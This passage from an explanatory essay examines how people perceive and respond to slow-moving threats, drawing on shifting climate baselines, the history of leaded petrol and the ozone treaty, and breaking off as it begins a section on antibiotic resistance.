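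Under the formula, as in the worked example, the gap between the actual and the expected temperature stays constant as long as temperatures rise at a steady rate. If they rise by *g* degrees a year, the gap is *g* times the average number of years people look back. At an illustrative 0.05°C a year, it would be between 0.1°C and 0.4°C, even though the total rise reaches 4°C after 80 years. A gap that small would be hidden by ordinary year-to-year variation.

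Moore and colleagues checked this with 40 simulations of the American climate to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The warming was very large relative to the 1981–2010 average but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and on average 26 per cent of years were cooler than people would have expected. This is a long extrapolation from less than three years of tweets. They acknowledge that temperatures in the scenario go beyond the range of their data, where people might react differently.

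Pauly's baseline shifts when one generation replaces another, which takes much longer than five years. If the five-year estimate is right, the same adults change what they consider normal several times in a decade or two. A threat that grows over 30 years could then go unnoticed both because adults forget earlier conditions and because newcomers never knew them.

The number of tweets is an indirect measure of what people notice. People may know that winters have changed but see no point in posting about it again. Twitter users also don't represent the public as a whole. News coverage may affect what people post, although media organizations wrote less than 5 per cent of a sample of the tweets.

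### Turning a slow trend into a yes-or-no record

Because the baseline moves, a slow trend might be easier to see in a different form. Grace Liu found an example as an undergraduate at Princeton, where people used to skate on Lake Carnegie. She estimated that the chance of the lake freezing had fallen from nearly 100 per cent in the late 1960s to about 20 per cent in recent winters (Princeton University, 2021). Residents who might have overlooked a small rise in average temperature felt the loss of skating.

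Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether the form of a climate record affects how much impact people perceive. In the main experiments, each of 799 participants saw one of two graphs of past winters in a fictional town. One showed each year's winter temperature (continuous data), and the other showed only whether the lake froze each year (binary data). *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains that the researchers generated the two sets of data with matching correlations, so the trend over time was equally strong in both.

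Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, and how much its temperature and the frequency of freezing had changed. Those who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change higher, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a value of 0.40 means that about 66 per cent of the people who saw the lake record gave a higher rating than the average person who saw temperatures, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The form of the graph clearly mattered, but the two groups' ratings still overlapped a great deal.

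The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they repeated the comparison with records from real lakes.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues used computational modelling and follow-up experiments with 398 people. They asked participants whether they noticed a shift in the data and which year had the biggest shift. People who saw the binary record were more likely to report a shift, and they agreed more closely on when it happened. The researchers conclude that binary data create an "illusion" of sudden change in a gradual trend.

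This might work because the lake freezes nearly every winter in the early part of such a record and hardly ever in the last part, so people can draw a line somewhere between the two. A temperature graph fluctuates as it rises and has no obvious place for one.

The researchers mention other possible reasons for the higher ratings, including an emotional connection to the subject and the ease of reading a yes-or-no graph. A frozen lake reminds people of skating and hockey more than a column of temperatures does. But an emotional connection would not explain why people agreed on the year of the shift, so the perceived break probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

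"Illusion" may also be a little too strong. Because freezing depends on a threshold, slightly more warming can turn many icy winters into ice-free ones when the average winter is already close to it. The frequency of freezing can therefore change faster than the temperature does. Someone who sees a fairly abrupt loss of ice may be partly right about the ice and wrong only in thinking that the warming was abrupt too. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told the environmental news site Grist that "We are not hoodwinking people", since both graphs represent the same amount of warming.

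### From noticing to acting

A graph also shows decades of winters side by side, while people outside the laboratory often have to remember them. Residents who rely on memory may adjust to a lake without ice much as the Twitter users adjusted to unusual temperatures. After eight winters with no skating, every year in their baseline would be ice-free. The yes-or-no record probably helps most while the change is under way, or when somebody shows people the whole record.

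Both studies concern salience, and neither measures mobilization. Participants in the lake experiments rated a fictional town and had nothing to give up. *Informing the Boiling Frog* leaves it to future work to find out whether the effect can lead to concrete action. In a preliminary comparison, Moore and colleagues found that counties that were warm relative to the moving baseline had higher levels of belief in climate change, even after adjusting for longer-term warming. They say the connection needs more work.

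The findings may not carry over to threats other than weather. Everyone feels temperature directly, and researchers can compare decades of daily measurements with what people remark on. The Twitter study covers only average temperatures, and its researchers expect that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. A slow threat that nobody can feel might be easier to overlook than warming, or people might judge it entirely from news reports, in which case their own memories would matter less. Freezing is also a natural threshold that residents already cared about. Anyone who proposes a yes-or-no threshold for harm from AI would have to choose where to put it, and the lake experiments do not show whether people would respond the same way to a threshold chosen for them.

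## Leaded petrol: factory deaths drew a response and slow poisoning did not

People can feel the weather change, but not a small amount of lead building up in their bodies. Americans took in lead from car exhaust for decades without any illness that most doctors would have recognized.

The lead came from tetraethyl lead, a liquid that refiners began adding to petrol in 1923 to stop "knock", the violent burning that occurs when an engine compresses its fuel more tightly for efficiency. The compound also caused a sudden disaster among the workers who made it, so its history shows how people responded to a fast harm and a slow harm from the same product.

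### Five deaths in one week

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of severe lead poisoning. The refinery's tetraethyl lead plant had only 49 workers, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'gift of God'?* (1985).

Since September 1923 the compound had already killed at least two workers at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and four at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Kovarik (2005) writes in *Ethyl* that nobody outside the companies understood what these scattered deaths meant. A local editor told *The New York Times* that DuPont suppressed such news, and the *Times* eventually found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at Deepwater over two years. The deaths at Bayway came all at once, just across the river from New York, and newspapers around the world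 put them on the front page.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, stopped sales nationwide on 5 May 1925. By then it had distributed about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. These figures come from *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, by a committee of medical experts (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). Rosner and Markowitz date the halt to the end of a conference on 20 May, but a union official there mentioned an earlier promise to stop.

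The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had called the conference to hear from industry, labour and public health experts. He told them that no federal law let his service control shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful (U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925)). Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that the government would have had that power if petrol were a food.

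### Looking for the wrong illness

The conference asked Cumming to appoint the committee to assess the danger to the public from retail sale and general use. But the investigation was better suited to detecting the kind of poisoning that doctors knew from factories.

The investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 77 drove cars on leaded petrol and 57 worked with it in garages or filling stations. Another 57 did the same kinds of work with unleaded petrol, and 61 came from industrial plants with heavy lead dust. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells in men who worked with leaded petrol, but no weakened muscles or discoloured gums. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled distribution and use.

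Howell and colleagues were right that the factory accidents involved the concentrated liquid and "threw no direct light" on the danger from diluted petrol. But their own study had a similar weakness. It covered working men exposed for about two years at most, and included no children and nobody who had lived beside a busy road for decades. It could easily have missed slow damage that didn't make people recognizably ill.

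The estimate of how much lead reached the street was also poor. It relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik objects that the engine ran for only 1,000 hours and that lead would build up inside an engine only at first.

A focusing event can direct attention to the wrong part of a threat. The deaths at Bayway made manufacturing look like the main problem, and the companies could reduce that danger by making their plants safer. Sales then resumed, although the committee had never established that decades of low-level exposure were safe.

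The committee acknowledged this gap. It warned that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and wanted Congress to pay for further research. That research never took place, and Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, continued the studies at the industry's expense instead. When a federal committee met in January 1959 to consider allowing a third more tetraethyl lead in petrol, its members prepared by reading the bulletins of 1925 and 1926, among other publications (U.S. Public Health Service).

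### Warnings about the public

A warning about the danger to the general public came before the factory deaths. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, wrote to the Public Health Service that tetraethyl lead could be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on industry data. In December Thomas Midgley, who had led the team that discovered the additive at General Motors, admitted to the Surgeon General that nobody had collected experimental data.

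In an April 1925 speech, Henderson predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates the speech to a month before the conference.

At the conference, Henderson explained why illness would be hard to blame on leaded petrol. A house painter might already carry as much lead as his body could tolerate, so a little more from exhaust fumes could make him ill. Ethyl could then fairly say that most of the lead had come from elsewhere. Henderson also thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognize mild poisoning from inhaled lead.

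Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, agreed that lead worked slowly and rarely caused striking symptoms. She said a factory could take precautions, and asked, "But how are you going to control the whole country?"

Industry representatives replied that they needed facts rather than fears. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the nation's oil go further, and claimed that its ordinary use had a perfect safety record. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that if the additive were dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. Rosner and Markowitz found from his letters that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which most people at the time did not know.

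The dispute was over the burden of proof. Henderson wanted manufacturers to show that a substance like leaded petrol was harmless before they sold it. Most public health experts at the conference thought it unfair to ban leaded petrol without proof that it did harm. Waiting for proof works badly with a slow poison, because people have to be exposed for years before anyone can prove the harm.

Leaded petrol caused little alarm among the sailors who handled it, according to a naval officer's testimony. The Navy had withdrawn two other anti-knock fuels because the men hated the smell and thought them toxic. The same men spilled leaded petrol on themselves without concern, and their officers had trouble making them wash it off.

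### How researchers traced the slow harm

From the 1920s to the 1960s, Kehoe's research shaped how doctors understood lead. He argued that lead had always been present in the human body, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold. In his experiments, people ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, and said that the public was far below it. On this view, lead in the blood was natural, so it could not be attributed to any particular cause and nobody needed to change anything.

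Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution while trying to calculate the age of the earth. Uranium decays into lead, so he needed exact measurements of the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, water, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. After he found ways to keep it out, he realized that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

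In 1965 Patterson reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed that recent layers held far more lead from human activity than pre-industrial layers. A 2025 review, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, estimates that airborne lead had increased between 100-fold and 2,600-fold when leaded petrol was at its peak. The ice gave researchers a baseline from before anyone's lifetime, which the fisheries scientists Pauly described had lacked.

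Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966, where Kehoe said his results were definitive. Patterson lost research funding over his stand and nearly lost his job. His measurements had shown where the lead came from. He was convinced that ordinary exposure made people ill, but his measurements could not show that it did.

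Herbert Needleman, a physician, supplied much of that evidence in the 1970s. He and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 primary school children, because teeth were a better marker of past lead exposure than blood. They then compared the lead in the teeth with the children's school performance. After adjusting for social class and other differences, they found that every measure of performance got worse as lead increased.

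The 1925 investigation could not have found this kind of harm, because a child who did slightly worse at school would not have seen a doctor for lead poisoning. Needleman's study could not settle how much of the harm came from petrol, since teeth also store lead from paint and other sources. It was also observational, so an unmeasured difference between the children could in principle have explained part of the result. Researchers in other countries found similar results. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but EPA reviewers dismissed the charge and a later federal inquiry cleared him.

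### Catalytic converters and the blood-lead survey

The United States began removing lead from petrol before this research was conclusive. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in three other pollutants from cars: carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. General Motors considered the catalytic converter the best way to achieve this. A converter cleans exhaust by passing it over platinum surfaces, which lead ruins, so new cars needed unleaded petrol.

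The EPA was also trying to regulate lead for health reasons. It proposed a rule in February 1972, but Hanson, the official who wrote it, struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*. The rule the agency announced in 1973 would have cut the average lead content from 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 in 1979. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges struck the rule down in late 1974. The full court restored it in 1976, ruling that the law allowed precaution without proof of actual harm.

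By then carmakers were already selling cars with converters, and filling stations were installing unleaded pumps. By 1985 unleaded petrol accounted for 60 per cent of sales. The health rule and the converters reduced lead over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate exactly. But owners of new cars needed unleaded fuel whatever the judges decided about health, so much of the reduction would have happened without the health rule. Smog in cities such as Los Angeles had helped to create the public pressure behind the 1970 Act, which was about dirty air in general.

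Cuts to lead in petrol that were already under way, partly to protect catalytic converters, then provided the strongest evidence that the lead reached people's blood. A national survey measured blood lead between 1976 and 1980, and Annest, Pirkle and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that it had fallen together with lead in petrol. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, a campaign group's summary of the research, credits the EPA's rules for the drop.

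Kovarik reports that average blood lead in children under six fell by 78 per cent, from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Other sources of lead may also have shrunk during those years, but blood lead fell in other countries too as they phased out leaded petrol, and coincidence is unlikely to explain all of these declines.

Doctors meanwhile lowered the blood lead level that defined poisoning in children, from 40 micrograms per decilitre in 1972 to 25 in 1985 and 10 soon after 1990. By that last standard, the average young child of the mid-1970s had lead poisoning.

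### The alternatives of the 1920s

Hamilton had asked the chemists in 1925 to find something other than lead. They already knew of several options. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol. According to a Commerce Department report that month, about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol as fuel. Standard Oil sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington that one of its executives privately rated equal or superior to leaded petrol. Midgley told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material, although in a 1922 paper he had described alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knock.

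However, lead was cheap and easy to add. About a penny's worth treated a gallon, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that the business could earn some $36 million a year. Alcohol was not prohibitively expensive either. Ford told a member of the Surgeon General's committee that producers could reportedly make it for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, the alcohol in a 10 per cent blend would have cost one or two cents per gallon of fuel, before subtracting the cost of the petrol it replaced.

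Supply would have been harder. Standard Oil officials expected sales of 15 billion gallons of leaded petrol in a year, and a 10 per cent alcohol blend on that scale would have needed 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol. Kovarik shows convincingly that the companies knew of alternatives and denied it in public, but not that the country could have switched quickly at the same price.

A substitute for lead also existed, but that gave nobody a reason to adopt it. The companies that would have had to switch were earning money from lead, motorists liked the extra power, and the federal government could not order a change. The conference organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but dropped the subject at the last minute. In the 1970s, by contrast, carmakers needed unleaded fuel to meet a legal deadline.

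### The 1985 rule and the global phase-out

By the mid-1980s some drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded, which damaged their catalytic converters. The EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) cites this fuel switching and engine tampering as a major reason for further cuts in lead.

The agency also had an economic case. Its *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) compared the expense of removing lead with the savings. According to the Cry Wolf Project, it put benefits $700 million above costs for 1985, largely because people would spend less on medical care and car maintenance. In March 1985, according to GAO (1986), the audit office of Congress, the agency issued a final rule that limited leaded petrol to 0.10 grams of lead per gallon from January 1986. The limit had been 1.1 grams until July 1985. A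 later EPA review of 15 of the agency's cost-benefit studies found that the lead study had produced the largest gain in net benefits, $6.7 billion.

No disaster came before the 1985 rule. Officials had indicators that tied the harm to leaded petrol, and most drivers were already buying unleaded. Those conditions had taken decades to develop, and much of the world took even longer to stop using leaded petrol. In 2002, 117 countries still used it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then led a campaign that helped countries upgrade refineries and overcome resistance from oil dealers. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

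| Step | Date | Time since Clark's warning of October 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethyl suspends US sales | May 1925 | 2 years 7 months |
| Committee finds no grounds for a ban | January 1926 | 3 years 3 months |
| EPA proposes a health-based rule | February 1972 | 49 years |
| US limit falls to 0.10 grams per gallon | January 1986 | 63 years |
| US ban for road vehicles takes effect | January 1996 | 73 years |
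| Last country stops sales for cars | July 2021 | Almost 99 years |

The suspension of sales in 1925 came little more than six months after the deaths at Bayway.

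## The ozone layer: a gradual threat that governments acted on

Thomas Midgley, who had led the team behind leaded petrol, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at the end of the 1920s. Refrigerators at the time used toxic or flammable gases, and CFCs were neither. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator on ozone in the 1980s, recalls that CFCs were cheap and had seemed "the perfect chemicals". By the 1980s manufacturers used them in thousands of products, from insulation to electronics.

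CFCs also thinned the ozone layer, slowly and invisibly. Governments agreed to restrict them 13 years after the first warning, far sooner than they had acted on leaded petrol.

### From a calculation to a treaty

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would destroy it. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last for decades and drift upwards. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

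Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. Because CFCs last so long, the damage would go on for decades after factories stopped making them.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, and manufacturers switched to propellants such as butane. The rest of the world mostly kept its CFC sprays, as Time magazine recounted in 1989, and total production kept growing. Meanwhile, the forecasts became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent.

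In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in the Vienna Convention to share information on CFCs and monitor the problem. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed because the convention contained no controls. But the convention let the UN Environment Programme start talks on a protocol that could include controls.

Two months later, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, *Nature* published the report of the ozone hole. Three British scientists had found that the ozone over the Halley research station in Antarctica fell every October to about 200 Dobson units, compared with about 300 in the 1960s. Compressed at ground level, the ozone would have formed a layer about two millimetres thick, down from three. The loss was so unexpected that the scientists first suspected their instruments and held back the data.

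No model had predicted the ozone hole, because the models left out the clouds that form in the stratosphere over Antarctica. These clouds form in winter, when a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent. Reactions on the cloud particles turn fairly harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns in spring.

| Date | Step | Evidence at the time |
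|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Laboratory chemistry and a calculation |
| 1978 | United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | Models, but no observed loss |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, without controls | Models that forecast smaller losses than before |
| May 1985 | Report of the Antarctic ozone hole | A large observed loss with no agreed cause |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: industrial countries to halve CFC use by the late 1990s | Cause of the hole still in dispute |
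| March 1988 | Scientists publicly tie the hole to CFCs | Measurements of chlorine compounds inside the hole |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC use by 2000 | Cause established |

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to comply than industrial ones, which partly explains why *Time* expected world CFC production to fall by only 35 per cent by 1999. In 1992 governments brought the end date for CFCs in industrial countries forward to 1996.

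### The hole and the fear of skin cancer

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar asks why the public took up the ozone problem and largely ignored climate change. He assumes that most people know little science, and argues that they understood the ozone threat because it fitted images they already had from popular culture, such as a protective shield penetrated by dangerous rays. The threat also produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk relevant to everyday life. Much of that relevance came from skin cancer, which anyone who sunbathed could imagine getting.

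The word "hole" probably also helped. It made a matter of degree sound like a yes-or-no fact, as a record of whether a lake froze does. The ozone had been thinning every spring since the 1970s, according to Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*, but the discovery was sudden, and most people heard of the hole as news rather than as the latest point on a trend.

Benedick gives the ozone hole a much smaller role. In Senate testimony, Benedick (2005) said that the treaty "was not a response to harmful developments or events" but preventive action against dangers that were still theoretical. He has maintained that negotiators set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it, and that they based their arguments on models of slow, worldwide ozone loss.

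Ungar and Benedick describe different people. Delegates could leave the ozone hole out of their scientific case and still take instructions from governments whose voters had read about it. Fear of skin cancer certainly reached Washington. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. Hodel disputed the report, but the ridicule that followed made it harder for the treaty's opponents to argue their case.

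The dates support Benedick in part, because the Vienna Convention had provided for talks on a protocol before the hole became public. But governments at Vienna knew much the same theory and could not agree on any controls. Two and a half years later they agreed to halve CFC use, although the cause of the hole was still unproven. Benedick is probably right about the arguments delegates made during the negotiations, but that does not show that the hole had little influence on how strict a limit their governments would accept.

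### Known manufacturers and late proof

CFCs were easier to trace than lead, which also occurs in nature. Virtually all the CFCs in the air came from factories owned by a few companies. DuPont was the largest producer in the world, and Allied-Signal was the second largest in the United States. Governments could therefore control production and trade without inspecting every refrigerator.

The link between CFCs and the hole was less certain. As delegates prepared for Montreal, researchers still had three possible explanations: chlorine, winds that brought up air containing little ozone, and changes in the sun's activity. To test them, research aircraft flew into the hole from Punta Arenas, Chile, in August and September 1987. Ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose. The scientists announced their first results about two weeks after governments signed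 the protocol, and an international panel set out the full case in March 1988. Benedick calls this the "smoking gun" and says nobody had expected it.

Governments could act on CFCs without proof that they were damaging the ozone layer, because they knew which product was under suspicion, who made it and what to restrict if the suspicion was correct. They took the long life of CFCs as a reason not to wait, whereas sales of leaded petrol had been allowed to resume because its harm was unproven.

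### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, which had made tetraethyl lead at Deepwater in the 1920s, defended CFCs half a century later. Smith (1998) divides its CFC strategy into phases. From 1975 to 1986, DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls and publicly denied that the science supported them. From 1986 to 1988, it lobbied for a quick, binding agreement and then for a stronger one.

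Newly discovered substitutes cannot explain the change, because DuPont had known of candidates for years. In a position statement, DuPont (1986) cited findings it had published in 1980 that several compounds were safe enough and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, uses of CFCs. One of them, CFC-22, does much less damage to ozone, and manufacturers already produced it in large quantities.

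The prospect of regulation had changed. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, says that the company suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 because it expected no political pressure to act. Greenpeace was campaigning against DuPont and may have chosen the least flattering motive. But the explanation fits the timing, since DuPont had broadly the same candidate alternatives in 1981 as in 1986 and acted on them only when controls looked likely again.

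Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why a treaty could even appeal to DuPont. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and regulation offered a few producers the chance of new, more profitable markets. The replacements would cost more to make, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs were on sale. A treaty would take CFCs off the market for everyone at once. A purely American law would have restricted DuPont but not its foreign competitors, and in 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

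Profit and the threat of regulation do not fully explain DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. The international panel published its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would end production. No new substitute had appeared in those three weeks. The findings may have persuaded DuPont, or the company may have realized that they would persuade governments to adopt stricter rules.

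Substitutes for some uses were still far from ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont had replacements for foam food packaging and for cleaning circuit boards, but warned of "changes in everyday living" if others came too late. Architects might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes. For refrigerators and car air conditioning, DuPont was counting on 134a, a chlorine-free compound. The compound needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

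The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes how the treaty and DuPont's decision then set off a research race, which drew in small firms such as Petroferm in Florida, which was developing a solvent. So governments needed plausible substitutes but did not wait for them to reach the market. DuPont also stood to profit from its replacements, whereas Ethyl had had no such interest in alcohol. Falkner (2005) concludes more generally that business interests in favour of regulation are a key ingredient of effective international environmental policy.

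### Why it paid to join

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States had good reason to act even if no other country did. He supports this with estimates from the Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Who carries out the protocol | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 65 to 1 |
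| All parties | 3,575 | 21 | 170 to 1 |

Most of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future. The totals therefore depend heavily on the value analysts put on a life and how much they discount later years. Even if the estimate of benefits were 60 times too high, the United States would still gain by acting alone.

Sunstein thinks these numbers explain why the Reagan administration, which generally disliked costly environmental rules, became the main force behind the treaty. A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) disputes that explanation, and the timing gives some reason to doubt it. The State Department authorized its negotiators to seek deep cuts in November 1986, but the White House economists did their analysis in 1987, when critics inside the administration were trying to reopen the decision. The numbers probably did more to protect the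 American position than to create it.

Most countries, by contrast, had an incentive to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. An OECD study of the protocol pointed out that CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released. A small country would get almost the same ozone layer whether it joined or not. It could let others pay for the protection, or even attract the CFC factories that were closing elsewhere.

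Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to ban trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. The American who negotiated the article came from the US trade office. In an oral history recorded by ADST, an association that interviews retired diplomats, the negotiator recalls that the State Department covered the cost because the trade office had no budget for environmental talks.

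The economist Scott Barrett has explained how such a ban makes membership worthwhile. Let *b* be the benefit a country gets from its own cuts, *c* the cost of making them, and *t*(*n*) the trade it would lose by staying out when *n* other countries are members. The country gains by joining if

*b* + *t*(*n*) > *c*

By Sunstein's figures, *b* alone far exceeded *c* for the United States. For a small country, *b* is close to zero, so its decision to join depends on trade. When the treaty has few members, outsiders can trade with one another, and *t*(*n*) is small. Each new member leaves outsiders with fewer trading partners, and past some number of members, every remaining country does better by joining. The threat to ban imports from outsiders was also believable, because a ban protected members' own companies and kept production from moving abroad.

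Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers using trade restrictions against greenhouse gases, as the ozone treaty did against ozone-depleting chemicals. He warns that climate trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Almost every traded good involves some greenhouse gas emissions, whereas the ozone treaty initially covered eight chemicals.

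The bargain included trade bans, but developing countries demanded extra time and a permanent fund to pay for new technology. Governments agreed to the fund in London in 1990. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that wealthy countries could afford such payments because the benefits of ending production were so large compared with the costs, mainly because substitutes were available or likely. Every country eventually ratified the protocol.

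### What might have happened without the hole

Some further controls on CFCs would probably have followed even if nobody had found the Antarctic hole. The United Nations already had its mandate to start talks. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs, so DuPont had reason to fear domestic rules. The panel of March 1988 found that ozone had declined by a few per cent over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. That decline would have supported Molina and Rowland's hypothesis even without the hole, though less dramatically and perhaps with more argument about measurement error.

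A complete phase-out by 2000 seems much less likely without the discovery of the ozone hole. Before the Vienna Convention, one group of governments had wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, and the European Community had wanted a cap on production capacity. Either would have been a natural compromise for governments that expected to lose 2 to 4 per cent of the ozone layer in the distant future. The hole showed that the models could badly underestimate ozone loss, and the proof of its cause removed the main argument for waiting.

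The discovery of the ozone hole probably affected the strength and speed of the controls more than whether governments adopted any, though a single case can't settle this. It also opened a policy window at an unusually good time, when negotiators had a mandate and the largest manufacturer had candidate replacements for CFCs. Neither would have been true in 1975. A long delay would have been harmful because CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere. One projection is that, without controls, CFCs and related chemicals could have destroyed up to two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065.

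### The recovery so far

The protocol has ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the old CFCs are still in the air. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

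Weather can obscure this progress in any one year. The 2025 hole was among the least severe in over two decades. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reported that its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and reported that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

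In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish the recovery from the effects of weather. They searched the satellite record for the pattern of ozone change across altitudes and months that a fall in ozone-depleting chemicals should produce, and found it. This is stronger evidence of recovery than several small ozone holes in a row.

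WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the international scientific assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. By late 2026 the expected date for the Antarctic had slipped to the 2070s, according to Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026), a news report based on NASA and European Space Agency material. That date is about a century after Molina and Rowland's paper and assumes that countries keep following the rules.

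## Antibiotic resistance: a known threat without mobilization

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first resolution on antimicrobial resistance in 1998. Prime ministers, the G20 and the UN General Assembly later took up the threat, but 28 years after the resolution only 22 per cent of countries reported a national plan that was both funded and fully carried out. By comparison, governments agreed to restrict CFCs 13 years after the first scientific warning.

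Antimicrobial resistance means that bacteria, fungi and other microbes survive the drugs meant to kill them. The best estimates of its harm concern bacteria and antibiotics.

### How antibiotic use selects resistant bacteria

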